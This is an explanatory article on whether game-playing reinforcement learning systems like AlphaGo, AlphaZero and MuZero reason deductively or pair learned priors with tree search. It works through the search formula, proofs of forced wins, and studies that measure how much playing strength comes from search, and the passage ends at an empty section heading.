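# Do game-winning reinforcement learning systems reason logically, or do they combine learned patterns with tree search?

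## What the dispute is about

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but Go programs had remained far weaker than the best humans, largely because nobody could write down what makes a Go position good. DeepMind's later programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and open counterparts such as Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go, went well past human level by training on games against themselves. People still disagree about whether such programs reason logically or combine learned patterns with tree search.

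Some people take the wins as evidence that these systems think ahead. They usually cite Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, and commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, which DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls "incredible foresight" in *From games to biology and beyond*. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" after seeing the move changed his mind.

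The computer scientist Nielsen offered the other reading soon after the match. In *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, Nielsen argued that the developers had found a way of "bottling" something very like a strong player's intuitive sense of position, which they then combined with a search through possible continuations. On this view, Move 37 does not require a long chain of reasoning. The move alone cannot settle the dispute, since the program could have placed the stone well either by working out what would follow or because similarly placed stones had tended to prove useful in training.

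Hassabis published his remarks on 10 March 2026, for the tenth anniversary of the match. Three days later, Queen Mary University of London published *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026), and Ars Technica published *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026). Both discussed *Impartial Games* (2022), in which Zhou and Riis found that AlphaZero-style training breaks down on larger boards of Nim, a children's game of taking matchsticks from heaps.

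### How the programs learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In these programs the input is a board position. One part of the network, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability, and another, the value network, estimates who will win. Training repeatedly changes the parameters by tiny amounts to bring the outputs closer to a target. As Nielsen points out, no one really understands why the network gets good, because its skill results from billions of small automatic adjustments.

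The 2016 version of AlphaGo first learned from human games. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes a stage of supervised learning on 30 million positions from 160,000 recorded games, with the human player's actual move as the right answer for each position. Reinforcement learning came next. In this kind of training, the program acts and receives a score for the outcome rather than a right answer, and its parameters are adjusted to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. In a board game, the score can be just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

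Reinforcement learning uses a great many games, which the program can generate through self-play, by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, starting with random moves and using no human games.

- The current network, together with a search, plays games against itself.
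- For every position in a finished game, the program stores the position, how strongly the search favoured each move, and who won in the end.
- Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its value estimates come closer to the actual results.
- The adjusted network plays the next round.

In about three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaZero later extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

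The programmers supply the rules, so the program can always determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game. It learns from game results which positions are good. Training never supplies a reason why a move is good or tests whether the network has one.

### A forced win as a logical statement

Logical deduction means reaching a conclusion that must be true given the rules, by steps that hold in every case they cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* contrasts deductive arguments, whose premises guarantee the conclusion, with inductive ones, whose premises only make it likely. For example, if all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, it is reasonable to conclude by induction that Smoothy is white, even though Smoothy may be black.

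A value network's estimate resembles the swan argument. Positions like this one have mostly ended in wins for White, so White will probably win. But chess and Go involve no chance, so every position is already a win, a loss or a draw if neither side makes a mistake, a fact about finite games that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913. A 70 percent probability that White wins therefore measures the uncertainty of the estimate.

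Stating such a result exactly takes a game tree. The root of the tree is the current position, a branch leads from each position to every position one legal move away, and the branches stop where the game is over. Now take the claim "White wins in three", counting only White's moves. Spelled out, it runs: there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move that wins. In logical notation, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

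∃w₁ ∀b₁ ∃w₂ ∀b₂ ∃w₃ : White has won

Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht (2012), in *The mate-in-n problem of infinite chess is decidable*, build this up one move at a time, which also takes care of wins that arrive early. White wins in zero moves if Black is already in checkmate. White wins in at most n + 1 moves if any of these holds:

- White can already win in at most n.
- It is White's turn, and some move leads to a position that White wins in at most n.
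- It is Black's turn, Black has a legal move, and whatever Black plays, White has an answer leading to a position that White wins in at most n.

The requirement that Black has a legal move is there to exclude stalemate, which is a draw.

Chess game trees are too big to print, but Nim has small ones. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose there are two heaps, with two and three counters, and it is White's turn. The claim is that White wins in at most three moves.

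White has five legal moves. Let White take one counter from the second heap, which leaves two and two. Black then has four replies:

| Black's reply | Heaps left | White's answer | How the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes both from the first heap | 0 and 2 | takes both from the second | White has taken the last counter |
| takes one from the first heap | 1 and 2 | takes one from the second, leaving 1 and 1 | Black takes either counter, White takes the last |
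| takes both from the second heap | 2 and 0 | takes both from the first | White has taken the last counter |
| takes one from the second heap | 2 and 1 | takes one from the first, leaving 1 and 1 | Black takes either counter, White takes the last |

Every line ends in a White win after two or three White moves, so the claim is true, and the opening move together with the table proves it. The players could produce 37 different complete games from the starting position, but the proof contains only six. It can skip the rest because White needs only one good move at each turn, but it must include every reply Black could make. If the third row were deleted, White might still win for years against opponents who never tried that reply, but the three remaining rows would not prove that White wins.

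In the fourth game in Seoul, AlphaGo lost after Lee Sedol played Move 78, which Google DeepMind also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A search that concentrates on likely moves would tend to skip such a reply, whereas a proof has to include it.

Logicians sometimes treat logical sentences as games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes a version in which one player makes the choices for "there is" and an opponent makes the choices for "for every". The sentence is true exactly when the "there is" player has a winning strategy, meaning a set of rules for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. The entry suggests thinking of such a strategy as a kind of proof.

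Computers have produced proofs of this sort for serious games. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is a draw if neither side errs. Part of their proof concerns the opening move 09-13, where the numbers name squares. If White answers 22-17, the result is a proven draw, so White can get at least a draw. To show that White cannot do better, they also proved that Black can get at least a draw against each of White's six other replies.

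A proof can also cover every reply with a general rule, without listing them. In the Nim table, White always makes the heaps equal, then copies in one heap whatever Black does in the other. After each copy the heaps are equal again, so Black can never take the last counter. The same argument proves a win for heaps of a million and a million and one, where nobody could write out the table. Brumleve and colleagues faced a harder case, a chessboard without edges, on which a queen may have infinitely many moves and no search could try them all. They proved that a computer can still always decide whether a player can force mate within a given number of moves. To illustrate why this is possible, if a distant move by a long-range piece gives checkmate, then so do all sufficiently distant similar moves by that piece, and one argument covers them all.

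A deduction about a game can thus be a complete tree or a general rule with a reason why it works. Playing a winning move is not, on its own, evidence of either. In the Nim example, only one of White's five opening moves wins, but a player choosing at random would find it a fifth of the time. Riis said in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

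### Three meanings of "generalise"

Hassabis writes that DeepMind "generalized" its Go system with AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. Zhou and Riis write that AlphaZero-style programs have trouble generalizing to all possible game states. Both statements can be true despite seeming contradictory, because whether a system generalizes is three separate questions.

One part of the dispute is whether a system reaches conclusions that hold in every legal position of a game. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it wins from the starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly in every legal position, including ones that good players would never reach. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction between solved games. A game is "weakly solved", as checkers is, if a strategy is known from the start of the game, and "strongly solved" if the result has been computed for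 every position that can arise. Zhou and Riis hold that AlphaZero-style programs fall short of expert play, most severely in impartial games, where both players have the same moves available. Silver and colleagues credit AlphaGo Zero with discovering a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts "from first principles", but this is not a claim about every position. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a critique of DeepMind's account, the psychologist Marcus describes the programs as hybrids of deep learning and older symbolic techniques such as tree search.

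Part of the dispute is whether a trained network can apply its skill to a different task without any change to its parameters. The new task might be a board of another size, a different game, or a problem that is not a game. Marcus holds that people adapt to such changes without starting over and that these programs cannot. The computer scientist Littman (2016) similarly calls AlphaGo's victory "a relatively narrow achievement" in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*. AlphaZero's success at three games does not contradict either view, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

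People also disagree about whether the same training method produces deduction when applied to logic or mathematics. The network may be trained from scratch for this, so that only the method of combining self-generated experience, reward and search carries over. Even if a program played Nim badly and was useless at everything else, the method used to train it might still yield valid proofs if the reward depended on a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Hassabis holds that the method does carry over, and cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2016, Nielsen raised the more modest possibility that networks might capture some of the intuitive judgement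 that goes into writing proofs. Zhou and Riis expect that games based on an abstract mathematical rule will need new methods, possibly ones that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

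## How a learned network and tree search choose a move

AlphaZero chooses a move by using its neural network to make estimates about the current position and then about hundreds or thousands of positions that could follow. A tree search determines which positions the network evaluates. AlphaGo Zero works in nearly the same way, and programmers built Leela Chess Zero to reproduce AlphaZero's results in chess.

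### From the board to a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as a function, (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the position, represented as a stack of grids shaped like the board. Chess uses 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. For the current position and each of the seven before it, one grid marks the current player's pawns, another marks the opponent's knights, and so on.

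The output p is a list of move probabilities, and v is a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and +1 (the player to move will win). The chess network has 4,672 move outputs, enough for every way a piece could travel from every square. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position. To get the priors, the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to one.

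The program could simply play the move with the highest prior. Instead it grows a tree from the current position, adding one position per pass:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate.** It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once, which gives priors for the next moves and a value. If the game is over there, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's value.
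3. **Back up.** It returns along the same path to the start. For each move on the path, it adds one to the number of visits and updates the move's average value. The sign flips at every step, because a good position for White is a bad one for Black.

AlphaZero made 800 passes per move during training, and AlphaGo Zero made 1,600. In a match, the program then plays the move with the most visits and keeps the part of the tree below it for the next turn.

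The "Monte Carlo" in the method's name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end. The 2016 version of AlphaGo still used some of these games, but Silver and colleagues dropped them from AlphaGo Zero, which judges positions with the value network alone.

More passes can change which move the system chooses. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) diagrams one AlphaZero search as it grows from 100 to a million passes, taken from a game against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The search explores advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually advances a different pawn to d5.

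### The selection rule

The score in the first step decides where the search goes. For a move a in position s, it is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value from all visits to the move so far. AlphaGo Zero counts it as 0 if there have been none.
- P(s,a) is the move's prior.
- N(s,a) is the number of visits to this move, and ΣN is the number of visits to all moves from s.
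- c is a constant that the programmers choose. A larger c gives the prior more weight relative to Q.

The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks when the search visits that move and grows slightly when it visits another. So the search will eventually visit every move with a prior above zero, but this can take a long time.

To see how long, suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1.5 and, for simplicity, every visit to a given move returns the same value.

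| Move | Prior | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 |

C is clearly the best move, but the network gives it a low prior. The search only learns C's value by visiting it.

All three scores are zero at the start. If the program breaks ties in favour of the higher prior, the first visit goes to A. A's score is then 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.70 × √1 / (1 + 1) = 0.625, B's is 0.375 and C's is 0.075, so A gets the second visit too. The search continues like this:

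| Visits so far | To A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.075 | A |
| 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.555 | 0.650 | 0.130 | B |
| 4 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.150 | A |
| 16 | 13, 3, 0 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.300 | A |
| 23 | 19, 4, 0 | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.360 | B (tied with C) |
| 24 | 19, 5, 0 | 0.357 | 0.306 | 0.367 | C |
| 25 | 19, 5, 1 | 0.363 | 0.313 | 0.788 | C |

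The search first tries C on visit 25, or on visit 24 if the tie is broken the other way. That visit returns a value of 0.6, and the search then visits C another 70 times in a row. C becomes the most visited move after 44 total visits, and after 100 the counts are 20 for A, 6 for B and 74 for C. A program that stopped after 20 visits would have played A without trying C.

If C's prior is lowered to 0.001 and nothing else changes, C's score before its first visit is 0.0015 × √(ΣN). A's score can never fall below its value of 0.1, so the search can't visit C until √(ΣN) passes 67, which takes more than 4,400 visits. The full formula puts C's first visit at about number 5,800. After 800 visits, AlphaZero's limit in training, C's score is 0.04 and the other two are at about 0.14, so the program plays A.

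The number of visits before the search first tries C grows roughly with the square of the odds against the move. Google DeepMind gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's Move 78. If C had that prior, the search would take about 460,000 visits to reach it. If all three moves had equal priors, the search would reach C by the third visit. Equal priors would work better in this example, but a Go position can have up to 362 possible moves, and a search that divided its visits equally among them would not get far beyond the first few turns.

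In a match, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, so it would make the 5,800 visits needed to reach C in about a tenth of a second. But the same rule applies at every position in the tree, and positions further down receive only a fraction of the visits. If 1 percent of passes go through a later position, the search could take 580,000 passes to try a reply there with a prior of 0.001.

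The search gives unvisited moves a value of 0, which means an even game on a scale from −1 to +1. If every move it has tried seems to lose, the untried ones look better and soon get a visit. The search therefore neglects unlikely moves mainly when it has already found one that looks acceptable.

### The search as the network's teacher

The priors come from training, and the training data come from the search. The search's preferences, which the network learns to match, are the shares of visits that each move received, called π. The game's result, z, is +1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this loss function:

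loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the value estimate was from the actual result. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares. The third term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. The programmers set the third term's weight, λ.

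In the first version of the worked example, 100 visits turn priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into targets of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.74. The second term is 2.37, and it would fall to 0.71 if the network's output matched the targets exactly. After enough training on positions like this one, the network would give C a high prior, and the next search could use its visits to explore the moves after C.

This works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 2,000 Elo points higher than its network alone. Part of the advantage comes from the rules, which determine the results of the finished positions that the search reaches near the end of a game. Training on those results improves the value estimates for slightly earlier positions, which later searches can use. AlphaZero repeated this cycle through 44 million games of chess in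 about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

The search can also give the network bad training targets. If the search in the example had stopped after 20 visits, the targets would have been 0.80, 0.20 and 0. Choosing moves at random according to the original priors gives an average value of 0.10, but choosing them according to these targets gives 0.08. Training on them would have made the network worse and the search even less likely to try C.

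In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give a similar counterexample with three moves and two visits. They changed the search to sample moves at random, weighted by the priors, and compare those. They proved that the move it picks is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network, provided the search evaluates the moves correctly. Their version was much stronger when trained with very few visits, though they note that the original AlphaZero works well with many.

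AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the current position during self-play so that it doesn't neglect moves. Each new prior is three-quarters the network's output and one-quarter a random number, and the random numbers add up to one. If C has a prior of 0.001 and its random number is 0.2, its new prior is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05, the same as in the first version of the example. Over millions of games, this gives most moves a chance. The program adds noise only at the current position, so this doesn't help unlikely replies further down the tree.

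Even after a long search, each move's share of visits depends on the network's initial move probabilities, called the prior. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), these shares approximate the solution to a trade-off between choosing moves with high estimated values and staying close to the prior. The approximation becomes exact only as the number of visits goes to infinity.

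The value estimate v also depends on how the program plays. It predicts z, the result of a game the program plays against itself, which may differ from the result of perfect play. If the program overlooks a strong reply whichever side it is playing, the game results never reflect that reply.

### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's tree depends on a simulator, written by the programmers, that applies the rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a learned model. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

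- The representation function turns the observed board into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a new hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The search runs much as before, but on hidden states. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the dynamics function three times without setting up the resulting board. In training, it takes a position from a finished game and follows the next five moves through the dynamics function. At each step, the loss compares MuZero's predictions with the visit shares, result and reward from that point in the real game. The loss doesn't require a hidden state to record where the pieces are.

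MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model also worked in searches much longer than the roughly 0.1 seconds per move used in training. With 10 seconds per move, MuZero played Go as well as a program that used the true rules and had the same time. In Atari video games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 passes, possibly because the model was less accurate there, according to Schrittwieser and colleagues.

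Every line in AlphaZero's tree is a legal sequence of moves, and any checkmate it reaches is real. MuZero guarantees neither. It gets a list of the legal moves in the current position, but deeper in the tree it relies on the network having learned to give low probabilities to moves that never occur in games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. So when MuZero's search finds a winning line, both the win and the legality of the moves are predictions.

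The following table shows what training supplies in each program and what the programmers supply.

| Part | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Priors and value estimates | training | training |
| Effect of a move inside the tree | programmers | training |
| Legal moves in the current position | programmers | programmers |
| Legal moves further down the tree | programmers | training |
| End of the game and winner inside the tree | programmers | training |
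| Results of the games it actually plays | programmers | programmers |
| Tree search and selection rule | programmers | programmers |
| Board-shaped input | programmers | programmers |

AlphaGo Zero's programmers also built in the knowledge that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, and used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. In both systems the programmers supply the search, which is why Marcus calls such systems hybrids.

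### Why an average is not a proof

Classical chess engines such as Deep Blue and the 2016 Stockfish use a different kind of search, called minimax. The engine looks ahead to some depth and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. These alternating choices follow the same pattern as "there is a White move such that for every Black reply". If every line reaches the end of the game, the result is a proof.

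Alpha-beta pruning lets minimax skip some branches without losing that guarantee. Suppose the engine has already found a move that secures at least 0.3 for White. It then examines a second move and finds a Black reply that holds White to −0.5. Black's other replies can't make the second move any better for White, so rejecting it without examining them is a small but valid deduction.

Most of what a classical engine does falls short of proof, because it usually stops searching long before the end of the game and relies on estimated scores. Engines also take less reliable shortcuts, such as assuming that passing would be worse than the best move, which is false in some endgames. According to Danihelka and colleagues, the top classical engines have since adopted neural networks for their estimates. Minimax still gives an exact answer whenever it examines every relevant line to the end.

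AlphaZero instead averages the values from all its visits. After 100 visits in the worked example, the position's average value is 0.46, although the player can choose C and get 0.6, because the average includes 26 visits to weaker moves. The average also changes slowly when the search discovers a problem. Suppose 100 visits to a White move have returned 0.8 on average, and the search then finds that Black can force a win a few moves later. If every further visit returns −1, the average takes 80 more visits to fall to zero and 1,700 to fall to −0.9. Usually the search would switch to another White move well before that. Minimax would change the move's value to −1 as soon as it had established the forced win.

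Replies that the search has not visited are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a proof. Suppose now that A, B and C are Black's replies to a White move, and that C has a prior of 0.001 but is a forced win for Black. White's move then loses. But for the first 5,800 visits to that move, the search tries only A and B, and the average stays at about −0.1, close to an even game. Leaving out C is like deleting a row from the Nim table. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes that Monte Carlo tree search shocked researchers for this reason. They were used to minimax, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack, whereas the new method skipped moves by design. Plaat adds that it still worked in Go, "and much better than minimax."

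Averaging makes sense when the values come from a neural network, because networks sometimes misjudge a position badly and minimax passes the largest errors up the tree. If ten moves are all worth 0 and the network overrates one by 0.3, minimax will choose that move and assign the position a value of 0.3. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel out when AlphaZero averages over many positions. But if the network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

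Before AlphaZero, averaging had performed poorly in chess. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) tested an older tree search without priors. With an ordinary chess program's evaluation function and 50,000 passes per move, it played only about as well as a minimax search that looked two moves ahead, counting each side's move separately. They attributed this to how often one careless move in chess lets the opponent force a decisive advantage. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where searches of depth two and depth eight disagreed significantly about the best move's value.

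AlphaZero nevertheless beat Stockfish in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its search still averages position evaluations, so most of the improvement over the older programs must come from the network's priors and values. The result shows that averaging can produce excellent chess, but an average still doesn't prove that a move is correct.

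The average approaches the true minimax value as the number of visits goes to infinity, but this does not guarantee a good estimate from any search that a computer could finish. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a one-player puzzle that Coquelin and Munos introduced in 2007. The player chooses up to 20 times whether to stop or continue. Stopping immediately earns 0.95, stopping at the second choice earns 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing all 20 times earns 1. With equal priors, AlphaZero's selection rule needs more than 10²⁰⁰ visits to reach the best ending for the first time, because every step towards it looks worse than stopping earlier. Trying every sequence of 20 choices would take about a million attempts. The result would not apply to a search that crossed off finished lines, but AlphaZero's rule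 does not do this. Even when a pass ends in a certain win, the program adds the result to the average like any other value.

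## How much playing strength comes from search

AlphaGo Zero can play without searching by choosing the move its neural network gives the highest prior probability. Silver and colleagues compared this version with the full program and its predecessors, giving each of those programs five seconds per move. They reported the results in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1.

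| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone, evaluating each position once, still came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that ran its search on 176 graphics processors.

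The 2,130 points only measure search during play. Search also helped to produce the other 3,055, because the network learned from earlier searches.

### Replacing search with training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far extra training can make up for less search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then tested networks from the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

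Training a network with ten times as much compute cut the compute it needed at play to about a fifteenth for the same playing strength. Suppose a network needs to search 225 positions per move to reach some level. A network with ten times the training would need about 15 positions, and one with a hundred times the training would need only one, which means no search at all. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at play than in training, since a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve the choices in every position the program might meet.

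Hex on a 9-by-9 board is a small game, and Jones's best programs matched MoHex, which plays it perfectly. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step up in board size. The exchange rate between training compute and search compute therefore doesn't show that replacing search with more training would be practical for a Go program.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind studied the uses of search in MuZero, which searches with a learned model of the game. MuZero normally searches to choose its moves in training games, to compute the targets its network learns from, and to choose its moves in the final test. The researchers switched these uses on separately in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. They scored the results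 on a scale where 0 is the level of an untrained network and 100 is the level of full MuZero.

| Full search chooses training moves | Full search computes targets | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no (looks one step ahead) | no | 46.7 |
| no | yes | no | 68.5 |
| yes | no (looks one step ahead) | no | 66.7 |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Search in the final test made little difference on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Looking two steps ahead during training was enough to produce reasonable play in Sokoban and even in Go.

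Hamrick and colleagues also tested breadth-first search, which ignores the priors and tries every move at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the true rules instead of MuZero's learned model. In Sokoban there are about five moves per position, so the program could evaluate each move once in five passes, and it then played the move with the highest value. It did much worse than a program that followed its priors without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates were least reliable for moves the policy would rarely choose, which breadth-first search also evaluates.

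Adding a search without priors made the program weaker, even though the rules and the value estimates were the same. This suggests that playing strength does not come from tree search alone.

### Chess without search

The best-known chess program without search was trained to copy another engine's evaluations, not by reinforcement learning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind took positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chances of winning. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce those estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning.

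Stockfish had produced its evaluations by searching, and the network learned to approximate them without searching itself. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorised positions cannot explain how well it does this. Its success shows that a network can store much of what search finds, but not that a program could have discovered the same things without any search.

This network's rating depends heavily on its opponents. The 270-million-parameter version was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess and 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. *CHSM8* (2026) puts it at 2,505, based on games against Stockfish. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to the common label "grandmaster" because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

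*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network trained on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. When the network played its top-rated move without searching, it reached a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the older network on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. It reached 2,466 when it instead compared value estimates for every legal move.

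With search, the same network also made Leela more than 100 points stronger than a convolutional network of similar size did, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Leela with search was rated 3,444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). That is about 1,000 points above the network alone, but the two ratings come from different scales, so the gap is only a rough guide. *CHSM8* tested a weaker model, ChessLFM, with and without search. Searching three moves deep raised its rating from 1,687 to 2,001 but made it about 30 times slower. Other networks that didn't search scored about as well as ChessLFM with search, or slightly better.

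Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer network by self-play, with no search in training or play. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. The run lasted only 2,000 training steps, so it is weak evidence of what longer training could do. They also trained a version purely on chess puzzles. It solved 96.8 percent of the puzzles in a large test set, up from 93.9 percent, but its playing strength fell by about 260 Elo points.

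Forced mates show most clearly what such a network lacks. Miłosz and colleagues gave the original network positions with a forced mate in one to five moves, and counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose preserved the forced mate.

| Forced mate in | Solved | Rough accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
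| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column estimates the network's accuracy on the first move. To solve a mate in five, the network has to find a correct first move and then solve the remaining mate in four. If the remaining positions are about as hard as the other mates in four, the first-move accuracy is 58.0 / 77.2, or about 75 percent. So the network solves fewer of the longer mates partly because it has more chances to make a mistake, and partly because it is worse at detecting a mate that is further away.

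A minimax search that runs every line to the end would solve all of these positions. The network's results look much more like those of a system that is very good at recognizing which positions contain a mate. These results don't rule out some look-ahead inside the network, and *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a chess model whose design encourages it.

### Strategy games without tree search

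Some programs have won difficult games without tree search. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. That same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, having learned first from recordings of human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In both programs, a network chose each action directly from what the player could see and a memory of earlier events.

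A more recent example is Generals.io, an online game in which players expand across a map they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors, with wins and losses as the only reward. The network beat the two strongest human players, one 189–67 and the other 32–18.

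Hidden information is one reason to do without search. A chess program can start its search tree from the current position, but a program playing the board game Stratego doesn't know the full position. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights another piece.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by self-play and used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the program's goal as an approximate Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Playing this way in Stratego requires bluffing and some randomness, because an opponent could exploit a player who always did the same thing.

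DeepNash reached third place on the games website Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by then, which makes the ranking weaker evidence of DeepNash's strength. DeepNash later won 19 games and lost 9 at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

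### Ataraxos

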